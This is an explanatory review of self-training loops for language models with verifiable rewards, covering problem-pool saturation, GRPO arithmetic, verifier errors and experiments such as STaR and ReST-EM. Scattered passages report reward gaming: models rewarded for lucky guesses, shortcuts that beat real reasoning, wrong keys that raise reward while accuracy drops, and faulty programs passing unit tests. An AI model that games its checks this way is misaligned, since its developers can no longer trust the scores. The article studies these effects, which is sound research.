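# Repeated self-training on a finite pool of problems with known answers

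## Self-training loops and how their problems can run out

In repeated self-training, a language model attempts each of a set of problems with known answers several times, a checking procedure marks the attempts, and developers train the model further on the correct ones. They then repeat the cycle with the improved model. People don't have to write worked solutions, but they do have to supply the problems and a standard of correctness that does not depend on the model (the ground truth). *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) lists as the first limitation of its version of the method that, for any new task, people must collect a moderately large set of problems before the loop can start.

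The set of problems, called the problem pool, is finite. As the model improves, it solves a growing share of the problems every time it tries them, and it learns little more from those. Researchers disagree about whether this is what stops such loops, and they do not always mean the same thing by saying that the problems have run out.

### One round on one problem

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) released GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 grade-school word problems, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, and the solver must work out how many each person gets. The four batches make 96 cookies, so the answer is 6.

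Suppose a model makes eight complete attempts, or rollouts, at this problem. They differ because the model picks each fragment of text partly at random. Four follow the reasoning above and get 6. Two forget to convert dozens into cookies, divide 8 by 16 and get one half. One makes a multiplication error. The last adds four and two to get 6. A program that compares only the final number with the stored answer keeps five of the eight, including the last, whose reasoning is wrong. Cobbe and colleagues noted that some solutions in their own data reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning, and that checking only the answer doesn't catch them.

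Developers combine the five solutions that passed the filter with those for all the other problems, then fine-tune the model on the collection, adjusting its parameters to make it more likely to write similar text. One pass of generating, filtering and retraining is called a round. In the next round, perhaps seven of eight attempts at the problem about Beth's cookies succeed, and in the round after that, all eight. Singh and colleagues sampled 32 solutions to each problem in MATH, a set of 7,500 competition problems for training, and kept at most ten correct ones per problem. Without the cap, easy problems would have dominated the training set because they yield the most correct solutions. Earlier loops, such as STaR from 2022, differ from this one in how they sample and in what they do with unsolved problems.

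### Verifiers, and the online version of the loop

The verifier is the procedure that marks an attempt right or wrong, and it usually takes one of three forms. Answer matching extracts the final answer and compares it with a key, as in the cookie example. For computer programs, unit tests run the code on chosen inputs and check the output. For formal mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean checks every step of a proof written in a special language, so a bad argument fails even if its conclusion is correct.

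Answer matchers, unit tests and Lean all make mistakes, but of different kinds. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, found that answer matchers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. For example, a crude matcher marks "0.5" wrong when the key has "1/2". In one audit it cites, four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the key. Unit tests tend to accept incorrect programs, because a handful of test inputs cannot cover everything a program might get wrong. Lean is strict about proofs, but it certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may not capture the intended problem.

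Most current work uses an online version of the loop called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). According to Gupta and Joshi, the name was introduced with a training recipe called Tülu 3, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 made the approach popular. Developers update the model after each batch of problems instead of waiting for a full pass over the pool, and the updated model attempts the next batch. The verifier assigns a reward of 1 to a correct rollout and 0 to a wrong one. Training now uses failures as well, making successful rollouts more likely and failed ones less likely. In GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, each rollout's score depends on how it compares with the other rollouts on the same problem, so a problem provides no training signal if all its rollouts succeed or all fail.

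### Pass rates and the three groups of problems

The pass rate of a problem, written *p*, is the probability that one rollout by the current model solves it. Five successes in eight put the estimate for Beth's cookies at 0.625, though with so few attempts the true value could be a good way off. A related measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of *k* rollouts succeeds. If the rollouts are independent, all *k* fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, and therefore

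pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

The two measures can differ greatly on the same problem. With *p* = 0.05, the model fails on 95 percent of attempts, but its pass@8 is about 34 percent and its pass@256 is above 99.999 percent.

Pass rates divide the pool into three groups. A problem is saturated if the current model solves it on nearly every rollout, and never-solved if every sampled rollout fails. The problems in between, which have both successes and failures in the same group of rollouts, are informative.

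These labels depend on the model and the number of attempts as well as on the problem. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) gave a small reasoning model 128 attempts at each of the 7,500 MATH training problems. It solved 2,455 of them every time and another 2,147 between 121 and 127 times, which left 2,898 with 120 successes or fewer. They planned to train with 16 rollouts per problem, so they counted a problem as saturated if the model solved it more than 120 times out of 128, a rate at which they could expect less than one failure in 16 rollouts. By that standard, 61 percent of the problems were saturated before training began.

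The label "never solved" is even less reliable, because many problems that look impossible during training are only unlikely to be solved on a given attempt. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) calculate that a problem with a success probability of *p* = 0.05 per rollout produces no success 66 percent of the time with eight rollouts and 19 percent of the time with 32.

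As training raises pass rates, problems move from never solved to informative to saturated, sometimes quickly. Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Composition-RL*, trained a four-billion-parameter model on 12,000 MATH problems and tracked the share it solved on every rollout. That share rose from near zero to over 50 percent within 50 training steps, then levelled off around 75 percent. They estimated that roughly 3,000 useful problems remained, but the true figure is probably nearer 2,400, since about 5 percent of the pool was still never solved late in the run. Chen and colleagues saw a similar shift with a different model. Over 20 passes through MATH, the share of problems it solved at least seven times in eight rose from 16.0 to 64.3 percent. Problems of intermediate difficulty stay useful longest. In a MATH run described in *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026), these were the ones that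 kept receiving extra rollouts.

During self-training, a model can also stop solving problems it could solve before. On three benchmarks outside the training pool, Chen and colleagues found 265 problems that the untrained model had failed in all 256 attempts. After two passes of training, the model solved 70 of them at least once in 256 attempts, but by the end of the run it solved only 38. It also stopped solving 152 of the 711 problems it could solve at the start. Some of this is luck, since the model solved 43 of the 70 new problems only once. The losses are harder to attribute to chance, because 32 of the lost problems had at least five correct attempts before training.

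### Four ways to run out

When a loop stalls and its developers conclude that they are out of problems, any of four things may have happened.

The most obvious way a pool of problems can run out is saturation, when the model already solves most of them reliably. In Xu and colleagues' run, for example, the model succeeded on every attempt at three quarters of the problems, so most of the attempts in each pass only confirmed what it could already do.

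The pool may instead still hold many problems that are too hard for the model to solve, so the loop never gets a first success to learn from. Adding more problems of the same difficulty would not help, but more attempts at each problem might if the pass rates are low but not zero.

The remaining problems may instead have wrong answer keys, so that the verifier marks correct solutions as failures. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2 percent of GSM8K problems contain serious errors, but even a small share can matter late in training. If 2 percent of a 12,000-problem pool had wrong keys, that would be 240 problems. In a run like Xu and colleagues', where about 600 problems were never solved, those 240 could make up two fifths of the problems that appear too hard. Wrong keys can also reward wrong answers. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*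 (2026), a model trained entirely on wrong keys earned a 149 percent higher average reward than on clean data, because the keys matched mistakes it already tended to make, but its accuracy got worse.

The fourth possibility is overfitting, where the model keeps improving on the pool but the improvement stops carrying over to other problems. In Chen and colleagues' run, success on the training problems climbed from 68.69 to 77.06 percent after the fifth pass, while accuracy on separate test problems stayed at about 72 percent. The plateau would not have been visible from the training curve alone. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found moderate reuse of problems highly effective when data are scarce, with clear signs of overfitting when each problem was used 100 times.

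The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), on a reasoning model from the company Zyphra, attributes most training plateaus to prompts that were too easy, prompts that were effectively impossible in the attempts allowed, or faults in the verifier or data that made a shortcut easier than real reasoning. It adds that such faults matter more near saturation, when small errors can dominate the remaining signal.

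A shortage of pretraining text and model collapse are related concerns, but both are separate from a self-training loop running out of useful problems. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, forecast that training sets would match the total stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. That limit applies to pretraining, when a model first learns from ordinary text. Model collapse is the decline in performance of a model that trains on its own unfiltered output. In *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026), for example, accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 45.5 to 41.4 percent over five rounds without filtering, but was 46.2 percent when a verifier filtered the answers.

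### The dispute over the limit

One position is that the supply of problems limits self-training. As models improve, their problems saturate, and harder replacements become increasingly expensive to write. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) cites diagnostic work in which a loss of differences between rollouts strongly predicts that training will stagnate. This is consistent with a supply limit, but a model that has mastered its pool has usually also trained for a long time, and other things may have gone wrong by then. More specifically, this position predicts that a stalled model should start improving again when given new problems of suitable difficulty.

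A second position is that the limit is the model's ability to find solutions it could not find before. The best-known statement of this position is a 2025 paper by Yue and colleagues. They observed that RLVR makes a model more likely to solve a problem in a single attempt, but less likely to solve it at least once in hundreds of attempts. They inferred that training only makes already reachable solutions more likely. If they are right, new hard problems would remain unsolved. Chen and colleagues dispute the inference because their count of newly solved problems suggests that training produces real gains, even though the total falls because the model stops solving a larger number of other problems.

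The third position is that neither is a lasting limit, because developers can reuse old problems or create new ones. Kim and colleagues took their model's rare wrong attempts at problems it almost always solved, started it partway through them, and trained it to recover. Its average over five mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.6 to 44.5 percent, compared with 40.9 percent after ordinary training on the full MATH pool. Xu and colleagues chained pairs of old problems into harder ones, producing a set of about 199,000 problems from 12,000. Zyphra used 400 programs that generate puzzles at adjustable difficulty. In self-play, a model writes the problems itself.

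The positions overlap more than the papers' titles suggest. Kim and colleagues also trained their model on 2,147 new problems of medium difficulty, and it reached 44.0 percent. So new problems restarted a stalled loop, consistent with the first position, but recycled problems worked at least as well.

Mathematical analysis can show what an update rule does to a problem with a given pass rate, for instance that under GRPO a group of answers that all receive the same verdict contributes nothing. It cannot show whether learning on one problem helps with another, which is the main question. Controlled training runs can, because they change one ingredient and hold the rest fixed, but their scale is limited. Chen and colleagues used models of about seven billion parameters, one training set and a single run per method. Kim and colleagues chose a model that had already mastered most of MATH, on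 the assumption that this would imitate the situation of frontier models.

Laboratories' reports about models they built are closer to real training conditions, but they rarely isolate a cause. Zyphra's developers used the current model to re-filter their pool between major stages and remove problems that had become too easy, so they evidently thought saturation was worth addressing. However, their before-and-after scores measure the combined effect of all the training stages, so they don't isolate the effect of filtering.

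## Why problems solved every time or never give no learning signal

Zyphra's developers removed problems that had become too easy, and the arithmetic of GRPO shows why this costs so little. GRPO treats the *N* rollouts on a problem as a group and converts each one's reward into an advantage, a number that sets how hard the update pushes the model toward that rollout or away from it:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

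In the example of Beth's cookies, five of eight rollouts were correct. The group mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so each correct rollout has an advantage of +0.77 and each wrong one −1.29. With seven correct out of eight, each correct rollout gets only +0.38, and the single failure gets −2.65. When all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero and the rewards contribute nothing to the update. The standard deviation is also zero, so programmers add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Some versions of GRPO also penalize the model for drifting from a reference model, and that penalty can still change the parameters.

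### How the signal fades as a problem gets easier

A problem loses most of its influence well before the model solves it every time. The reward is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. Squaring a 0 or a 1 changes nothing, so the average squared reward is also *p*. The variance is the average squared reward minus the square of the average reward, so it is *p* − *p*² = *p*(1 − *p*). The standard deviation is therefore √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which peaks at 0.5 when *p* = 0.5 and falls to 0 when *p* is 0 or 1.

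In a very large group where a fraction *p* of rollouts are correct, each correct rollout has an advantage of √((1 − *p*)/*p*) and each wrong one has −√(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Multiplying these advantages by each type's share of the group gives √(*p*(1 − *p*)) for the correct rollouts and −√(*p*(1 − *p*)) for the wrong ones. Kim and colleagues use this to show that a problem's weight in the update equals the standard deviation of its reward.

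Real groups are small, which makes things worse. All *N* rollouts succeed with probability *p*^*N* and all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance of a mixed group, the only kind that produces an update, is

1 − *p*^*N* − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

The formulas give the same values for *p* and 1 − *p*:

| Pass rate | Weight in very large groups | Average weight in groups of 8 | Chance that a group of 8 is mixed | Chance that a group of 32 is mixed |
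|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| 0.95 or 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.81 |
| 0.99 or 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.28 |

In very large groups, a problem with a pass rate of 0.99 has a fifth of the weight of a problem with a pass rate of 0.5. In groups of eight, it has about an eighteenth, because most of its groups contain no failures.

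Developers can discard the uniform groups and draw more problems until the batch is full, a technique called dynamic sampling that Xu and colleagues used. This keeps the batches informative but takes more and more rollouts. At *p* = 0.99, it takes an average of 13 groups of eight, or just over 100 rollouts, to find one mixed group. Larger groups don't solve this, since a group of 32 takes four times as many rollouts but is less than four times as likely to be mixed.

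### Training only on correct solutions

Filtered fine-tuning, which trains on correct rollouts and discards the rest, doesn't compute advantages, so none can cancel. A saturated problem fills the training set with correct solutions. The mathematics of this kind of training explains why the model still learns little from them.

Singh and colleagues derive it from expectation-maximization, a standard statistical method for fitting a model when part of the data is missing. Here the missing part is the solution, since people supply only the problem and its answer. Let π(*y*) be the probability that the model writes solution *y* to a given problem. With an exact verifier, the pass rate *p* is the sum of π(*y*) over all correct solutions. The goal is to raise log *p*, but nobody can list every correct solution, so the method works with a lower bound instead. For any probability distribution *q*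 over correct solutions,

log *p* ≥ −KL(*q* ‖ π).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far *q* is from the model's own distribution. It is zero only when the two are identical. (The general version has another term for graded rewards, which is zero when every solution under *q* is correct.)

The method alternates between two steps:

- The expectation step holds the model fixed and finds the *q* that makes the bound as high as possible. This is the model's own distribution with the wrong solutions deleted and the remaining probabilities divided by *p*, so that they add up to 1. Sampling rollouts and discarding the failures draws from exactly this distribution.
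- The maximization step holds *q* fixed and changes the model to bring π closer to it. This means raising the average log-probability of the filtered solutions, which is ordinary fine-tuning.

Neither step can lower the bound, so with unlimited samples and perfect training, a round never reduces the average of log *p* over the problems the model can solve.

After the expectation step, the distance between *q* and the model is exactly −log *p*. In natural logarithms, that is 3.0 for a problem with *p* = 0.05, 0.69 at *p* = 0.5 and 0.01 at *p* = 0.99. The correct solutions to a saturated problem are almost exactly what the model would have written without further training. For a problem with *p* = 0, *q* does not exist, because deleting the wrong solutions leaves nothing.

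The same argument gives the size of the first training step. The bound touches log *p* where training starts, so the two have the same slope there, and the expected first step follows the gradient of log *p*. Progress can be measured by the log-odds of success, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The gradient of log *p* equals 1 − *p* times the gradient of the log-odds, so it vanishes as *p* approaches 1. Between *p* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.95, this factor falls to a tenth of its value. GRPO's factor in large groups, √(*p*(1 − *p*)), falls only to 44 percent, because GRPO also uses the rare failures. The comparison reverses on hard problems, where filtered fine-tuning gives a problem at *p* = 0.05 nearly its full weight, as long as the model has solved it at least once.

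Two details of Singh and colleagues' procedure complicate this. Their training objective weights each problem by its number of correct solutions, so before any cap, the expected first step follows the gradient of *p* instead of log *p* and shrinks toward zero as *p* approaches 0 or 1. Keeping at most ten solutions per problem partly undoes this weighting. They also fine-tune the original base model in every round instead of continuing from the latest model. Problems that the latest model always solves are therefore still useful, because the base model has to relearn how to solve them, but they don't improve the new model much beyond the previous one.

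Training on saturated problems can do harm even when the expected step is zero, because the expectation averages over all the solutions the model might have written and the training set contains only a few of them. Suppose a model solves a problem every time and is equally likely to use any of 20 methods. Ten sampled solutions will cover about eight methods on average. Fine-tuning repeatedly on those ten makes the eight methods more likely and the other twelve less likely. The pass rate stays at 1, but the model's outputs become less varied, which can hurt performance on other problems that need one of the lost methods. GRPO avoids this loss of variety because a group of all-correct solutions produces no update.

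### Waiting for a first success

On hard problems, the model may have to make many attempts before it has anything to learn from. If each rollout succeeds with probability *p*, the first success takes an average of 1/*p* rollouts. That is 20 rollouts at *p* = 0.05 and 1,000 at *p* = 0.001. A loop that gives every problem eight rollouts per pass would need about 125 passes through the pool to solve a problem with *p* = 0.001 once. If *p* is exactly zero, the model will never solve the problem, however many rollouts it gets.

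An update based on a problem's first success is also noisy. When one rollout in eight is correct, GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65 and each failure −0.38, so a single solution determines half of the update. An appendix to *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) proves that the update's signal-to-noise ratio rises with the number of successes, other things being equal. With only one success, there are no other correct solutions to average out its accidental features, such as odd notation or an unnecessary detour.

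The success may also be a fluke, like the rollout that got the cookie problem right by adding the wrong numbers. Such flukes are a small minority of the correct rollouts on a problem with a pass rate above one half. But if a model reasons correctly through a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts and guesses the right number once in 100, ten out of every eleven rewarded rollouts would be guesses, and training would reinforce guessing. Answer matching is particularly vulnerable to this, since Lean would reject such a solution.

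### A pool of 1,000 problems

A made-up example shows how these effects combine over several rounds. A pool contains 1,000 problems. At the start, the model has a pass rate of 0.9 on 400 of them, 0.5 on 300, 0.05 on 200 and 0 on the last 100. Each round multiplies the odds of success on every problem by four, so a pass rate of 0.5 (odds of 1 to 1) becomes 0.8 (4 to 1). Each problem gets eight rollouts. The mixed-group formula gives the expected number of informative problems:

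| Rounds completed | From the 400 at 0.9 | From the 300 at 0.5 | From the 200 at 0.05 | All informative problems | Average pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 228 | 298 | 67 | 593 | 52.0% |
| 1 | 79 | 250 | 157 | 485 | 66.4% |
| 2 | 22 | 115 | 198 | 335 | 77.1% |
| 3 | 6 | 35 | 175 | 216 | 84.9% |

The groups in a row may not add up exactly because of rounding. The number of informative problems falls by nearly two thirds in three rounds, and the gains in the average pass rate shrink from 14 points to 11 and then 8. At first, problems with pass rates of 0.9 and 0.5 supply almost all of the signal. After three rounds, four fifths of it comes from problems that the model originally solved one time in 20. A developer who looked at the pool before training would probably have misjudged these problems, because the model would have failed about 234 problems on all eight rollouts, though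 only 100 of them were beyond it.

Adding new problems slows the decline, and how much depends on their difficulty. If developers add 100 problems with a pass rate of 0.5 before each new set of rollouts, the number of informative problems after one, two and three rounds becomes 584, 517 and 436. Each new problem is informative for an expected 2.4 sets of rollouts, so if the additions continue, the count settles at about 237. Problems that start at 0.05 raise the count more slowly, but each is informative for about 3.6 sets, and the count settles at about 361. New problems at 0.9 are informative for only 0.8 sets on average, and new problems at 0 add nothing. Keeping the count at its initial level of 593 in the long run would take about 250 new problems per round at a pass rate of 0.5, or about 165 at 0.05.

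All of this depends on the constant factor of four, which is assumed rather than measured but has some theoretical basis. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an idealized update that maximizes reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the previous model. The best new distribution is the old one with each output's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and then rescaled. With rewards of 0 and 1, this multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/β) in every round, whatever the pass rate. A β of about 0.72 gives a factor of four.

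The update is calculated over every possible output, but a real loop samples only eight per problem. At the start, the 133 problems from the 0.05 group that the model failed on all eight rollouts would give no update of their own. The example therefore probably overstates how fast hard problems become informative, unless the model improves on them by training on others.

### When the verifier is exact

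Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analyses a complete GRPO loop with an exact verifier. The analysis assumes that each round finds the best possible output distribution for every problem, subject to a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model. Because the penalty refers to the original model and not to the previous round's, the gains don't simply compound. If *p* is the pass rate in the previous round, Mroueh's formula amounts to

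new odds = original odds × exp(1/(β√(*p*(1 − *p*) + ε))),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Under mild assumptions, the pass rate converges to a fixed point, and Mroueh proves that this point is always higher than the original pass rate. The original pass rate has to be above zero, since multiplying odds of zero by anything still gives zero.

The fixed point can be well below 1, so a loop can stall on problems that the model solves only some of the time. With β = 1, a very strong penalty that makes the effect easy to see, a problem that starts at a pass rate of 0.5 approaches 1, but one that starts at 0.05 settles at about 0.31. A weaker penalty would fix that stall, but fresh problems would not. Kim and colleagues set the penalty to zero, so it cannot explain the plateau they saw.

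The loss of signal near *p* = 1 comes from limited sampling and limited step size. Mroueh's formula has neither limit, because its rounds use exact averages over all outputs and optimize completely. It therefore seems to conflict with the fading weights described earlier. The factor that multiplies the odds is smallest at *p* = 0.5 and grows toward both ends, so nearly saturated problems should improve the fastest. Under the formula, a failure that occurs once in a million rollouts still gets its full, very large negative advantage. A real loop would almost never sample that failure, and it takes small steps whose size depends on how often each outcome occurs. A method that finds rare failures with fewer rollouts could recover some of the lost signal.

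### When the model judges its own answers

Much of the theory of self-improvement covers a harder case, in which the model has no ground truth and must judge its own answers. Some of its conclusions still hold when an exact external verifier checks the answers, but some of the best known do not.

Song and colleagues start from the idea that checking an answer is often easier than producing it. Their central measure, the generation-verification gap, is the accuracy of a model's outputs after a verifier filters or reweights them, minus their accuracy before. For the model to improve, they say, its outputs must vary in quality, the verifier's scores must carry information about that quality, and training must reproduce the filtered distribution faithfully. In their experiments, models with 7 to 72 billion parameters graded their own answers to GSM8K problems and trained on the ones they accepted.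 The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every model size.

Despite that result, loops with ground truth may not stop after three rounds. An exact verifier removes every wrong answer, so the filtered accuracy on a problem is 1 whenever *p* is above zero. The gap is then the average of 1 − *p* over the pool, counting never-solvable problems as zero. In the made-up pool, it starts at 38 percentage points and is still 5 points after three rounds. It reaches zero only when the model solves each problem either every time or never. With self-grading, the gap can reach zero much earlier, when the model's grades no longer separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

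A 7-billion-parameter model solved about 2 percent of Song and colleagues' four-by-four sudoku puzzles, and its gap was slightly negative, so its own judgments were useless for training. A 72-billion-parameter model solved about 9 percent and had a gap of 17 points. But a short program can check a completed sudoku perfectly, and with that checker the smaller model could learn from every correct grid it produced.

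Song and colleagues also found that self-graded training reduced pass@k for large *k*, a sign that the model was trying fewer different approaches. They attributed this mainly to the model settling on wrong answers that it had accepted as correct. When they repeated the experiment on one model with ground-truth labels, the decline disappeared. However, Chen and colleagues' model stopped solving some problems over a much longer run, even though it trained with ground truth. Although exact labels prevent convergence on wrong answers, a model can still converge on a few of its right answers.

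Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, argue that a model can improve without outside information because training makes its existing knowledge easier to access. In their main theoretical case, which they call sharpening, a response's score is the probability that the model would write it, and training shifts probability toward the most likely response. This helps when the most likely response is also a good one. They call a model sharpened if it gives the most likely response a probability of at least 1 − δ on all but a small fraction ε of problems.

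Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any sharpening method that only samples responses and reads off their probabilities needs a number of samples roughly proportional to the average of 1/π(*y*\*) across problems, where π(*y*\*) is the original model's probability for its most likely response, *y*\*. If the method samples every problem equally, the number also grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε². Choosing the number of samples separately for each problem reduces this factor to 1/ε. Fine-tuning on the best of many samples comes close to the minimum, provided the model is flexible enough to represent the result. They also show that reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can sometimes avoid needing this many samples, if the class of models has a suitable structure. These results concern the number of samples needed, so they don't predict how accuracy changes over rounds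 of training.

With an external verifier, the natural counterpart of the theorem's average is the average of 1/*p*, the expected number of rollouts until the first success. The theorem doesn't cover that case, but the practical lesson is similar. For the 900 solvable problems in the made-up pool, this average is 5.6 rollouts, and the 200 problems with *p* = 0.05 account for almost four fifths of the total. Giving each problem the same number of rollouts wastes most of them on problems that needed only one or two.

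An external verdict adds information to the loop that the model could not have worked out from its own outputs. The less predictable the verdict, the more information it adds. If the model solves a problem with probability *p* = 0.5, each verdict carries one bit. At *p* = 0.99, a verdict carries 0.08 bits on average, and if the model always or never solves the problem, the verdict carries none.

### A predicted training curve

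Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, do predict a curve. They measure the model's uncertainty in two ways. The solver's uncertainty, *U*ₛ, is the average negative log-probability of an ordinary response. The verifier's uncertainty, *U*ᵥ, is the same quantity for the best of several responses, which the model selects using its own scores and probabilities. The gap *G* = *U*ₛ − *U*ᵥ drives learning, and both uncertainties fall in proportion to a function *E* of that gap:

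d*U*ₛ/d*t* = −α*E*, d*U*ᵥ/d*t* = −β*E*.

Here *t* is training time, and α and β are rates of improvement (this β is unrelated to the penalty in the earlier formulas). If the verifier starts out better than the solver, the solver improves faster (α > β), and *E* is approximately a straight line, *kG* − *b*, then subtracting one equation from the other shows that the gap shrinks at a rate of (α − β)(*kG* − *b*). The gap and both uncertainties therefore approach their limits exponentially, with most of the improvement in the early rounds. The final gap is *b*/*k*, which need not be zero. For a given starting verifier, a larger initial gap leads to a better final solver.

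Sun and colleagues fitted exponential curves to ten epochs of training on mathematics problems. For the model Phi-4-mini, the curves explained more than 90 percent of the variation in uncertainty in four settings. But many processes that level off would produce a good fit over so few points. In the made-up pool, the average pass rate also climbs quickly and then flattens, although the verifier is perfect throughout and the slowdown comes entirely from the pool. A good exponential fit can help predict where a run will end, but it doesn't show why progress slows. Sun and colleagues call their mathematical model phenomenological, meaning that they chose its equations to match observed behaviour and did not derive them from how networks learn.

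Their equations also predict that outside help can raise the limit and that its timing hardly matters. To test this, they replaced some of the model's selected responses with responses from DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model. On MATH training problems, Llama-3.2-3B reached 49.2 percent accuracy without help and an average of 52.5 percent with it. The timing mattered more than predicted. The model reached 53.5 percent when all the help came in the first epoch and 51.3 percent when it came in the eighth. On GSM8K, the help slightly lowered accuracy.

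The exponential form need not hold for a loop with an exact external verifier. In Sun and colleagues' model, the limit depends on how well the language model can select among its own responses, while ground truth selects correctly from the start. Both uncertainties also measure confidence, and a language model can become more confident while being wrong. Learning still slows as the selected responses become indistinguishable from ordinary ones, which in the expectation-maximization derivation happens when −log *p* approaches zero.

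### What one problem teaches about another

The formulas for advantages, waiting times and odds treat every problem as if it had its own model. Mroueh makes this explicit by optimizing each problem's output distribution freely, instead of adjusting one set of shared parameters. In a real network, an update on one problem changes the pass rates of others. For a small step, the effect depends on how closely the two problems' gradients align. Learning one problem helps with the other if the gradients point in similar directions and hurts if they point in opposite directions. Pass rates alone are not enough to predict which will happen.

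This matters because developers rarely care about the training problems themselves. They want the model to improve on problems it hasn't seen, and any gain on a separate benchmark comes from transfer. Song and colleagues acknowledge that mastering simple tasks might indirectly help with harder ones that need similar skills. In their experiments, though, the only improvement beyond what filtering predicted came from models learning to write answers in the required format.

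Transfer could also change the forecast for the made-up pool. Suppose that practice on the other 900 problems raises the 100 impossible ones to a pass rate of 0.01. With eight rollouts per problem, about eight of the 100 would then be informative. If their odds quadrupled each round like the others, that number would rise to about 27 after one round and 70 after two, while the rest of the pool was running out of informative problems. Without transfer, the pass rate on these 100 problems would stay at zero however long the loop ran.

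## Experiments that retrain in rounds

In one of the first self-training loops for language models, practice on easy problems made harder ones solvable. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to add whole numbers by writing out the working digit by digit. Before training, GPT-J got fewer than 1 percent of two-digit sums right and almost none of the longer ones. In the basic version of the loop, it stayed poor at sums of a given length until it was good at sums one digit shorter.

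Transfer of this kind did not sustain the loop on other tasks. Between 2022 and early 2025, several groups built loops that retrained models in separate rounds and stopped them for different reasons.

### Problems the model never solves

In each round of STaR, the current model wrote one solution to each problem, with a few worked examples in its prompt. Zelikman and colleagues then fine-tuned the original GPT-J on the correct solutions. Problems the model failed to solve added no training data, so improvement ended once the model stopped solving new ones.

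For each problem the model failed, STaR gave it the correct answer as a hint and asked for reasoning that led to that answer, which the paper calls rationalization. If the reasoning reached the answer, it was added to the training set without the hint, as if the model had solved the problem unaided. A hint can therefore produce a training example even from a problem the model never solves on its own. In the addition task, one round with hints raised accuracy on two-digit sums to 32 percent, and the model began to learn sums of several lengths at once.

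On other tasks, the benefit of hints varied. CommonsenseQA has 9,741 multiple-choice training questions about everyday situations. Hints raised the share with a usable solution from 69.7 to 86.7 percent, and accuracy on separate questions rose from 68.8 to 72.5 percent. On GSM8K, hints supplied solutions to only 0.5 percent of the problems, and accuracy was 10.7 percent with hints and 10.1 percent without. After more than 30 rounds, over 70 percent of the GSM8K pool still had no usable solution to train on.

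GPT-J may have been able to solve many of those problems. It made one attempt per problem in each round, at a low temperature (a setting that makes a model stick to its most likely output), so it could easily have failed every time on a problem with a pass rate of 0.2 at a higher temperature. Zelikman and colleagues tried higher temperatures as a substitute for hints, but the resulting models were worse because more solutions reached the right answer through wrong reasoning. This happens more easily on CommonsenseQA, where a random guess among five options is right one time in five.

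Singh and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that hints, too, substantially increased the number of correct answers with faulty reasoning, so they chose to draw many samples per problem instead.

Zelikman and colleagues also made an early attempt to refresh the pool by adding longer sums around the 20th round of the addition run with hints. They kept the number of training examples per round constant. Accuracy on the original lengths appeared to improve quickly, and the model solved many nine- and ten-digit sums, which were longer than any it had trained on, but training became less stable. They did not report a matching run that continued with only the old sums, so the improvement might have come partly from the extra rounds.

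### Training gains that stop carrying over

ReST-EM, the loop that Singh and colleagues built in 2023, used Google's much larger PaLM 2 models. They ran it separately on the 7,500 MATH problems and on 2,342 introductory exercises from APPS, a set of programming problems with unit tests. They drew 32 samples per problem for MATH and 64 for APPS. With the same cap of ten correct solutions per problem, one round could yield up to 75,000 training examples for MATH and about 23,000 for APPS.

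Accuracy on the training problems rose roughly linearly with each round, but accuracy on separate test problems did not rise as steadily. On MATH, most of the test gain came in the first round. On APPS, test accuracy fell in the second round. The loop was still worth running, since the largest model finished 6.34 points above its starting accuracy on MATH, and the best gain on APPS was 6.4 points.

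Singh and colleagues suspected overfitting to a small set of problems, and pointed out that it was worse on APPS, which has less than a third as many problems as MATH. This fits the widening gap between training and test accuracy, but the two pools differ in more than size. Some of the rise in training accuracy on APPS may have come from incorrect programs that passed the unit tests. The train-test comparison also used the largest PaLM 2 model for MATH and a smaller one for APPS.

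The model had solved only about 5,000 of the 7,500 MATH problems at least once, so a third of the pool had never entered the training set. A lack of unsolved problems therefore cannot explain the slowdown on MATH.

They also varied the size of the pool, though only for a single round on MATH. A pool of 1,000 problems produced a significant gain, and larger pools generally produced more. However, 4,000 problems gave a slightly worse result than 2,000, which they attributed to possible random variation in fine-tuning. Repeating the runs to measure that variation would have taken too many resources. The test shows that a first round needs few problems, but not whether a larger pool would have kept the third or fourth round productive.

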